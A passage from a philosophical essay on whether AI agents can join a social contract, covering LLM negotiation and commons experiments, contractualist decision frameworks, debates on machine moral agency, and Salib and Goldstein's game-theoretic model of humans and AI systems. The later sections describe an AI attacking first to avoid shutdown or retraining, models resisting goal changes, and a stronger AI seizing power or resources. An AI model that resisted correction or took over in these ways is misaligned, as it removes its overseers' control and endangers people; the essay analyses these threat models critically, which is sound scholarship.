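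On boards where neither player could reach the goal alone, players did worse with a contract in ordinary language than with no contract. Both reached the goal in 61 per cent of these games without a contract, 79 per cent with a contract written in code and 46 per cent with one in ordinary language. Both kinds of contract covered roughly 1.3 squares per player, although each player needed help with two. Players with ordinary-language contracts did worse because they made fewer further deals, often saying that the contract already covered what they needed.

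On the boards where only the blue player needed help, and so was the weaker party, coded contracts raised its average score by 68 per cent and left the red player's about the same. When players could bargain over final points instead of squares, the terms were often lopsided. On 39 per cent of these boards, the agreement had only one player receiving points from the other. A red player that made take-it-or-leave-it offers finished 7.4 points ahead on average. Models can therefore drive the sort of bargain with a weaker party that Gauthier's critics feared, simply by pursuing their own scores.

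Haiku 4.5 appealed to fairness in 74 per cent of its contracts, compared with 39 per cent for the other models. Human negotiators often appeal to fairness because it works, and Haiku 4.5 could have learned the tactic from their writing without caring more about fairness than the other models did. All six models date from 2025, most played each board only once, and none had a reputation to protect. Newer models, or the same ones in repeated games, might behave differently.

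### Common resources and common names

Sharing a resource among several agents is harder, because no single partner can punish a cheat effectively. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues studied this with a simulation called GovSim. In one scenario, five agents fish the same lake. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to 100 tons, so a full lake can supply each agent with ten tons a month indefinitely. Most of the 15 models they tested fished the lake out, and even the best sustained the shared resources in fewer than 54 per cent of runs.

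The agents did better when a prompt made them consider what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, trace this method to Kant and regard it as a promising route to cooperation in such problems. But the prompt also included the sustainable catch, already calculated, so some of the improvement may have come from better arithmetic and not from concern for the other fishermen.

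Better arithmetic can also make agents less cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado gave each of four players 100 points to keep or put entirely into a pool, which was doubled and split equally. A player who gives gets only 50 of those points back. GPT-4o gave 96 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, gave 20 per cent. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also reported that the o1 models struggled to cooperate over many rounds, while some ordinary models kept cooperation high.

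Newer models have replaced these, but the contrast is still instructive. An agent that wants only points should keep them, which has long been the textbook solution to the game. Training had rewarded o1 for solving problems correctly, so it may simply have solved this one. GPT-4o may have been imitating the generous way people talk about sharing. The experiments in which people played with computers raised a similar doubt about human generosity.

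In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli gave language models a simpler problem, like that of Hume's rowers. In each round, two agents picked a name from a list and scored points if they picked the same one. Each agent had access only to its own recent rounds, yet the whole population settled on a single name. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had shown no preference, and a committed minority could sometimes get everyone to switch. The instructions gave the agents a reason to match but didn't specify which name to use. The result was a convention in Hume's sense that required no sympathy, although the agents had no incentive to break it.

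A convention may suit everyone who follows it and still harm other people. For example, two shops' pricing programs might settle on the same high price, and their customers would then pay more.

### Building agreement into a system

An AI system could take outsiders into account if its designers made it consider what everyone affected would agree to. Levine and colleagues' ideal is the agreement people would reach with perfect information and unlimited time. They describe a contract as something self-interested agents join because each of them gains. That view is contractarian in spirit, despite the word "contractualism" in their title, but they say much of the approach would also work with Scanlon's test.

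One measure of how good an agreement is, is the product of what each person gains from it. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compares this product with the more familiar sum of the gains. In one of its examples, three groups of equal size have to choose between plans to make medical visits cheaper.

| | Group 1 saves | Group 2 saves | Group 3 saves | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
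| **Unequal plan** | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| **Equal plan** | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The unequal plan has the larger sum, but the equal plan has the larger product. When sums and products ranked plans differently, people strongly preferred the plan with the larger product. Moore and colleagues tested language models in 2024, and the models' answers often differed from people's.

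Working out the ideal agreement is usually impossible, so Levine and colleagues would give an AI system several cheaper methods. It could apply an existing rule, simulate a negotiation, or bring the people concerned together. It should choose the method *m* with the highest value of

E[(Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*ₙ) − *C*(*m*)],

where Δ*u*₁ is what the first person gains from the arrangement that the method produces, *C*(*m*) is the cost of using the method, and E marks an average over what the system doesn't know. If two colleagues want the same meeting room, the rule that the first to book it gets it is cheap and nearly always good enough. If a village may lose its only clinic, asking the villagers is worth the trouble.

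The product gives everyone some protection, because it is zero if anyone gains nothing. But the system measures gains against what people would have without an agreement. If the conquered islanders would otherwise work under guard, one extra sack of grain counts as a gain for them. Somebody also has to decide who is among the *n* people. The formula doesn't solve either problem, and both are old ones for contract theories.

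Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, follow Scanlon more closely. In their worked case, a household assistant knows that someone, say Clara, has secretly smoked a cigarette, and it has to decide whether to tell another person, perhaps her partner David. It reasons in four steps:

1. It records the undisputed facts. The information is Clara's, David would receive it, and Clara has not consented.
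2. It looks up how much each person's values are at stake, and ignores anything below 2. Privacy matters to Clara at 3, and autonomy matters to David at 2, since he could make better-informed choices if he knew.
3. It builds an argument for each person. Clara's privacy is a reason not to tell, and David's autonomy is a reason to tell.
4. It compares the strongest arguments on each side. Since 3 is greater than 2, it says nothing.

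If Clara had consented, her objection would have failed and the assistant would have told David. Adding more people like David would make no difference, because the framework compares objections one at a time, as Scanlon does when he weighs Jones's electric shocks against each viewer's disappointment.

The weights are the framework's weak point. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues admit that people could manipulate them, and David would win simply by giving his autonomy a weight of 4. In practice, they expect designers to set the weights or infer them from the context. People can also ask for too little. Adam sincerely thinks it fair that Eve rests every third year, so he would report a low number and lose, although under Scanlon's theory he could reasonably reject the arrangement. Scanlon was concerned with how strong people's reasons are, but the framework measures how strongly they object. Marcos-Vidal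 and colleagues acknowledge that they link the weights to reasonable rejection only informally.

### Paying because one owes it

Suppose a player in the board game promises to pay for its partner's next two blue squares, and does. It may have paid because it hoped for a favour later, because people in the books and conversations it learned from usually keep their promises, or because it owed its partner the chips. Scanlon and Darwall would regard only the last reason as moral, but the game records the same score in each case.

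Other experiments could partly separate these reasons. A promise is owed to someone, who can release the promiser from it. If the partner announced halfway through that it no longer needed the second chip, a player motivated by what it owed the partner would not hand it over, while a player that merely followed the rule "do what you have announced" still would. If the partner still needed the chip but had nothing left to offer in return, a player interested only in its own score would keep it.

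The way players respond to a broken promise would be equally revealing. The injured player might complain that it had been wronged, or just stop dealing with the other player, as a sensible trader stops using an unreliable supplier. The player at fault might make amends even when it had nothing more to gain. Wyse and colleagues measured points, inequality, unmet promises and bargaining tactics, but none of these measures shows whether either player treated the promise as an obligation.

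A language model might still pass such tests by imitation, since its training data includes many apologies. Researchers would need cases that were absent from that data and in which imitation and obligation would lead to different conduct. The simple programs require no experiment. Tennenholtz's two sentences show that the program cooperates because the texts match, and that nothing in it refers to what the other player is owed.

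## Whether artificial agents could be members of a moral community

A machine might conceivably be a moral agent without being a moral patient, able to keep its promises and be held responsible for them even though nothing could hurt it. The theories in the earlier sections set very different requirements for membership in a moral community, so a machine that met one theory's requirements could easily fail another's.

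### Moral zombies

The strictest requirement is that a moral agent must be able to feel. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, defends this requirement using the philosophical idea of a zombie, an exact physical copy of a person that has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, protect the weak and sometimes betray its friends, as people do, but without feeling pity or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms are already partial moral zombies because they help decide who gets a job and who goes to jail but experience nothing.

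Véliz argues that an entity that feels nothing cannot value anything. What we call its values are only "items on a list", perhaps with numbers attached. It therefore cannot act for moral reasons and isn't responsible for what it does. A robot that offers to carry someone's shopping is following an instruction, because it does not know what aching arms feel like. Véliz also describes software that some American for-profit colleges use to find customers by targeting people in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The software cannot wonder whether this is wrong or look for more ethical work.

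Véliz calls her view Humean. It requires less than Midgley's, since an agent needs only some experience of pleasure and pain. For example, a woman who has never given birth can still feel for another woman in labour because she has been in pain herself.

Part of Véliz's 2021 argument is out of date. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, but people now argue with language models every day, and the models often change their answers. They sometimes change them in response to bad reasons too, so this doesn't show that they understand good ones. But her central claim is about feeling, so the models' improved conversation doesn't refute it.

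Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, answers Véliz. She imagines building a robot with every human capacity except consciousness and asks what it would lack. In her view it could have beliefs and desires, use moral concepts, weigh reasons and explain why an act was wrong. It would not know how pain feels, but it could know what causes pain, that creatures try to avoid it, and that this counts against causing it. A blind woman can likewise have the concept of red, and most of us understand why it is wrong to torment an octopus although we can't imagine its suffering.

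Véliz can say that we at least know what some suffering is like, and can extend this knowledge to the octopus. Semler doubts that a little experience is enough to understand other kinds of suffering, since having only been sad does not give a person an understanding of severe depression. But that person knows that a mood can hurt, which a creature that had never felt anything would not know. Semler admits that her claim is partly speculative, because no entity yet has moral understanding without consciousness. She thinks her opponents must explain why the missing knowledge matters so much.

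In one of Véliz's examples, a moral zombie is standing on a woman's foot, and she asks it to move because it is hurting her. Véliz doubts that a creature that has never felt pain could respond to that reason. Darwall's passenger, who had the same complaint, could also object that it was *his* foot, and nobody needs to have felt pain to grasp that. This suggests that Véliz's argument is strong for duties to relieve suffering but much weaker for duties to pay debts, keep promises or wait one's turn.

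Véliz also cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence without moral emotion does not produce moral agency, but studies of people with that diagnosis give her less support than she assumes. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, made a similar comparison in 2010, writing that if morality depends on emotions, robots that merely followed rules would be "psychopathic" and dangerous. But he pointed out that human morality also relies on appearances. For example, we can't inspect a colleague's remorse, so we accept his apology because he looks and sounds sorry. He thought robots might learn to produce the same appearances, which could make them "quasi-moral" and fit to join in much of our moral life.

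Appearances are useful among people because they are hard to fake for long. But an engineer can make a robot look sorry whether or not it will do the same thing again, and we then can't use its expression to predict its conduct.

### Bargaining without feeling

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, sets a different requirement. He describes an artificial system that can foresee the results of different actions, assess how they would benefit or harm itself and others, make commitments, and control its conduct accordingly. We could negotiate terms of cooperation with such a system, and both sides could keep them. This kind of social-contract reasoning, he writes, "does not presuppose a capacity for qualitative experiences or emotions akin to humans".

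Railton grants that loyalty, guilt and forgiveness help human beings a great deal, but he argues that other mechanisms could serve the same purpose. A nurse may understand a patient's fear partly by feeling a little of it herself. A machine could instead infer the fear from the patient's behaviour, predict what would make it worse, and give the patient's wish to avoid it "intrinsic weight" in its decisions, without feeling any fear.

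The prisoner's dilemma is a simple illustration of this idea, because a player that gives enough weight to the other's payoff does better by cooperating. The calculation doesn't involve feelings, but such a player is no longer an egoist. Railton therefore agrees with Midgley that an agent may need some concern for others, but disagrees that it has to *feel* that concern.

Véliz would call the weight another item on a list. It may also be insecure, because a designer who can set it at 0.6 can presumably set it at zero. Railton hopes this would be difficult in a very intelligent system. He thinks the abilities to learn about the world and to respond to ethical matters have a common root. Infants have to predict other people, and they do it better once they understand that others have their own goals and beliefs. He compares this to how a foraging animal maps the layout of a wood, and not only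 the view from where it stands. Infants also watch how adults treat third parties to find out which adults they can learn from.

Railton adds that learners do better together if they are honest with each other. Self-driving cars that pooled their data would learn to drive safely much sooner than cars that kept their data to themselves to gain an advantage over the others. Railton says schemers can benefit from a community of honest inquirers, but he doubts that they could build one. If he is right, removing a system's ethical sensitivity would also damage its intelligence. Véliz disagrees and thinks almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

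Railton's evidence does not fully support his conclusion. An honest community benefits everyone in it, which gives a clever system, like Hume's sensible knave, a reason to want other systems to be honest, but not necessarily to be honest itself. An accurate understanding of other people's goals is also as useful for deceiving them as for helping them.

Railton cites companies, universities, unions and governments as existing examples of agents that bargain without feeling. They pursue their own goals, sign contracts and hold themselves to norms, though none has a unified consciousness or emotions. People have learned to deal with them, mostly by building other institutions to keep them in check, and Railton calls this work unfinished.

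But corporations are made of people who do feel. When a chemical company stops dumping waste in a river, it may do so because an engineer felt guilty or a director was ashamed. Semler notes that a company contains consciousness in its members even if it has none as a group. So the example of corporations doesn't show that an agent with no feeling anywhere inside it could do the same.

The analogy still has some force. A bank keeps paying interest into a forgotten account even when no employee has ever heard of the customer, so keeping an agreement does not always depend on somebody's feelings at the time. But employees set up the payments, and human judges would enforce them. Tennenholtz's matching programs, unlike a bank, have no members, but they still keep a bargain in a mechanical way.

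### Making peace pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein take up the more urgent question of how people and machines could avoid destroying each other. They consider AI systems that match or exceed people at most valuable work, make long-term plans, and have goals that differ at least partly from ours. Under present law, such a system would be property, and its owner could switch it off or retrain it at will, backed by the police and perhaps the army. The system would foresee this and have reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein call this situation a state of nature and give it the following payoffs.

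| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An attack here means anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so it includes retraining the AI. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the situation might be a milder game, but they model it as a prisoner's dilemma partly because that is the hardest to solve.

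Some obvious remedies fail. Threatening the AI with punishment adds no deterrent, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. A peace treaty is worthless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

A legal right not to be deleted works only within narrow limits. Suppose the law makes people who exploit a peaceful AI leave it an amount *t* out of the 5,000 they would otherwise get. The AI will put up with exploitation only if *t* is more than 1,000, its payoff from fighting back. People will prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone only if 5,000 − *t* is more than 3,000, so *t* must be less than 2,000. Salib and Goldstein use 1,500, which satisfies both conditions. But if a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, *t* has to be more than 1,000 and less than 999, which is impossible. Even when the arrangement works, it is rather sinister, because if people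 became kinder and left the AI alone, the AI would do best to attack them.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who injure them. A laboratory might give an AI computing time for its own projects in return for a cure for a cancer. Each side would value what it received more than what it gave up, and war would end all such exchanges. Salib and Goldstein point out that the AI needs property rights as well, because a contract is no use to a party that can't keep its earnings.

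We can represent all of each side's future gains from trade by adding an amount *g* to its payoff from peace, which becomes 3,000 + *g*. Once *g* is above 2,000, a side does better by keeping the peace with a peaceful partner than by attacking it. Mutual attack remains stable, so each side also needs some confidence that the other will keep the peace. If *g* is 3,000, keeping the peace is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If *g* is 11,000, a 10 per cent chance is enough. The game is again a stag hunt, and Salib and Goldstein hope that AI systems would take a law granting the rights as evidence that people intended to cooperate.

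An AI with property would also have something to lose, so the threat of a fine could influence it. Véliz says that nobody can punish an entity that feels and values nothing. She may be right about punishment, but a fine could still change the conduct of a system that was saving for computing time. Salib and Goldstein would not extend every human right to machines, because they think that rights to privacy, unlimited copying and self-improvement would probably make people less safe.

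The proposal is a version of Hume's example of the two harvests, with a machine as one of the neighbours. It could keep the peace without creating a moral community, just as Kant's devils could live under good laws without being moral. The machine keeps its contracts because it benefits from trade, and it would object to someone cheating a stranger only if it lost something as a result.

### When the machine is much stronger

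People might one day be in the position of Hume's weak creatures, to whom the strong owe gentleness but not justice. Defenders of the social contract therefore have to explain what would make a much stronger machine keep its bargain.

Salib and Goldstein's main answer is the economists' idea of comparative advantage. Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost work. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her even though Alice is faster. In the same way, an AI that cared only about discovering prime numbers might be better than people at everything and still pay them to maintain its computers, because that would leave it more computing power for finding primes.

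This depends on what the machine is short of. If it is short of chips, it can employ people without giving any up, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, people use up what it needs. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Comparative advantage explains how the strong can gain by trading with the weak, but it doesn't show that they gain more from trade than from force. The invaders, for example, did better by enslaving the islanders once guards became cheap. Betty would still have her comparative advantage at tax returns if Alice locked her in the office. Salib and Goldstein point out that war kills workers and so destroys the gains from their work, but a conqueror need not kill the people it wants to put to work.

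They also argue that conflict destroys resources. Suppose that a war between people and a machine would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gave them more than that. If the machine were stronger, the terms would be worse for people. If it had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5 per cent of resources, the machine could expect about 90 per cent from fighting and people just under 5. A peaceful bargain would still be possible, but it would leave humanity with about 5 to 10 per cent of everything.

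As the machine becomes more certain to win and stands to lose less by fighting, that share shrinks towards nothing. Salib and Goldstein concede that "at the limit of AI power, no human-AI cooperation is possible". They think only an extraordinarily powerful machine could reach that limit, because it would have to win before people could even burn their own crops. That is a reasonable argument that the bargain might last a long time, but it gives people no claim on the machine once the bargain fails.

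Gauthier's proviso would not protect people from a much stronger machine, since such a machine would not need willing partners, and Wiggins's solidarity binds only human beings. Hume's "laws of humanity" would still require the strong to be gentle, but in his account they get their force from sympathy. People who lived beside such a machine would therefore depend on its having something like sympathy, or respect for their claims, the motives that Hobbes and Gauthier tried to do without. How much weight Railton's machine gives to other people's goals would then matter far more than any contract it had signed.

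### Making claims and answering them

The contractualists' requirement is closer to Darwall's second-personal competence, which includes holding oneself to other people's claims. Véliz similarly describes accountable beings as those who can recognise other people's interests and claims and are open to blame when they ignore them.

Language models already do some of this, at least in words. A model can explain why a customer has been wronged, draft the complaint, and apologise when the complaint is about itself. It is much less clear that models hold themselves to any standard. In the board game with coloured chips, one model handed over nearly all the chips it had promised and another almost none, though both could no doubt have explained why keeping promises matters.

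Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into parts that are easier to examine. An agent has to notice what is morally relevant, treat it as a reason for or against acting, and change its decision when the reasons change. For example, an agent who is dividing money between two people should change her decision if she learns that one of them has stolen from the other. Researchers could check whether a model does this, and whether it also changes its decision for reasons that shouldn't count, such as one person's better spelling. These checks would test the model's judgment, but to find out whether it sticks to that judgment, researchers would have to test it when doing the right thing would interfere with whatever goal it was pursuing.

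Blame creates another difficulty because it involves expectations about the future as well as judgments about the past. When a friend apologises for forgetting your birthday, you expect him to remember the next one. A language model without added memory carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so its apology commits it to very little. It is also hard to say who apologised. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems, but suggest that millions of copies with the same goals might be best described as a single actor. If one copy breaks its word, anyone who wants to assign blame has to choose between that copy, all the copies, and the company that trained them.

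A member of a moral community must also be able to refuse. Railton notes that children of three or four will question an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair, and he argues that artificial agents should be able to do something similar. He admits that this is dangerous but thinks it more dangerous to build highly capable agents that can't. But systems can refuse for very different reasons. A system that won't help to defraud pensioners may be responding to the pensioners' claims. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals, which looks more like Hobbes's state of nature than like conscience. To tell these apart, an observer needs to know whose interests the refusal protects, and whether the system would still refuse if its own interests were not at stake.

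### Joining a morality that others made

Midgley thought that morality, like language, could occur only among naturally social beings. Language models complicate that comparison because they use language very well without being naturally social. They learned English from the writing of people, who developed it through centuries of social life, so Midgley may still be right that only social creatures could have started a language. But if morality is like language in this respect, her claim about how it begins does not determine who can take part in it later.

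Railton had already drawn a similar comparison. He observed that systems were learning grammar and meaning from large amounts of text, without anyone programming the rules in. He asked whether the same general methods could pick out what matters ethically in human dealings. He suggested that a good translation program might render a famous line of French verse as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" rather than "Where are the snows of previous years?", even though it had never felt nostalgia.

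The best reply on Midgley's behalf is that an agent can use moral words fluently without sharing the community's concerns. Someone who always uses the word "cruel" correctly may not mind cruelty at all, whereas correct use is all we can ask of someone who says "yesteryear". A person can belong to a community of speakers just by speaking, but the members of a moral community are also supposed to care whether people keep its standards. Snare's immoralist didn't care, yet he knew perfectly well what was fair and would have discussed it very well. Fluency therefore allows an agent that doesn't care to pass for one that does.

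This reply is good, but it changes the basis of the objection. The objection now excludes a machine because it lacks concern, if it does lack it, rather than because of where morality came from or because the machine's ancestors did not live in groups. Training might supply concern, just as it supplied grammar.

Evidence from inside a model could help to settle whether it has concern for others. Suppose that a pattern of activity in a model represents another person's distress, and that the model becomes gentler when researchers strengthen the pattern. The model would then be doing more than talking about distress, because the representation would be affecting how it acted. But a novelist can represent a character's terror in detail without caring about anyone, and the same representation might help a model to frighten people as well as to comfort them. Researchers would need to find that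 the representation consistently led the model to act for the other person's good, including in situations unlike any in the training text. That would be concern of the kind that Railton and Semler describe, but Véliz would still want to know whether the model felt anything, which the pattern's influence on behaviour doesn't show.

Midgley's claim about origins might also become relevant again. If machines came to do most of the writing from which later machines learned, they would be maintaining a human practice themselves rather than joining it as newcomers. Populations of language models can keep a convention going, as they did when they settled on common names. It is harder to know whether they would keep objecting when someone wronged a stranger, once few of those around them had ever minded such wrongs.

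### Whether to build candidates for membership

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people decide what place machines have in a moral system, because people make both the machines and the system. She therefore rejects the idea that examining machines closely enough could reveal where they belong. She treats ethics as the whole set of behaviours that maintains a society, so she sees admitting machines as moral agents or patients as a decision about what sort of society we want. She advises against admitting them as either.

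Bryson argues that it would be wrong, though not necessarily impossible, to build a machine that deserved membership, because we could easily avoid doing so. If a machine were a moral patient, we ought not to make it suffer, put it in competition with us or make it needlessly mortal. The simplest way to respect these duties is to build machines to which nobody owes them. She concludes, "We are therefore obliged not to build AI we are obliged to." She would also hold a machine's owner or operator responsible for what it does, or its manufacturer if it malfunctions. Véliz likewise worries that a company that can blame its algorithm has less reason to design it carefully.

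This is sensible advice for someone designing a robot to lift hospital patients, since that robot doesn't need to fear being switched off. It is less helpful once someone has ignored it, and Salib and Goldstein doubt that governments could stop everyone from building more ambitious systems. Bryson's definition of ethics also makes membership depend too much on what the existing members decide. Slave-owning societies maintained themselves for centuries by behaviour that excluded slaves. Bryson can say that abolition made these societies more equal and their laws more coherent, but Scanlon can say that the slaves' objections had force all along. If a machine could suffer, its suffering would matter in the same way, whether or not the existing members had accepted the machine as one of them.

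The theories disagree just as sharply about whether machines could be moral patients. Véliz thinks that present algorithms are neither agents nor patients because they feel nothing. Semler allows that a machine without consciousness might be an agent and yet be owed nothing for its own sake. Carruthers's theory would seem to protect an unfeeling machine that could govern itself by rules, but not a dog, which feels a great deal.

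The law could give AI systems some rights before this dispute is settled. A company can sue for breach of contract although nobody thinks companies can suffer, and Salib and Goldstein propose rights of this kind for AI systems. These rights would do little for a machine that could suffer but could not bargain or follow a rule. Like an infant, it would need a trustee to object on its behalf.
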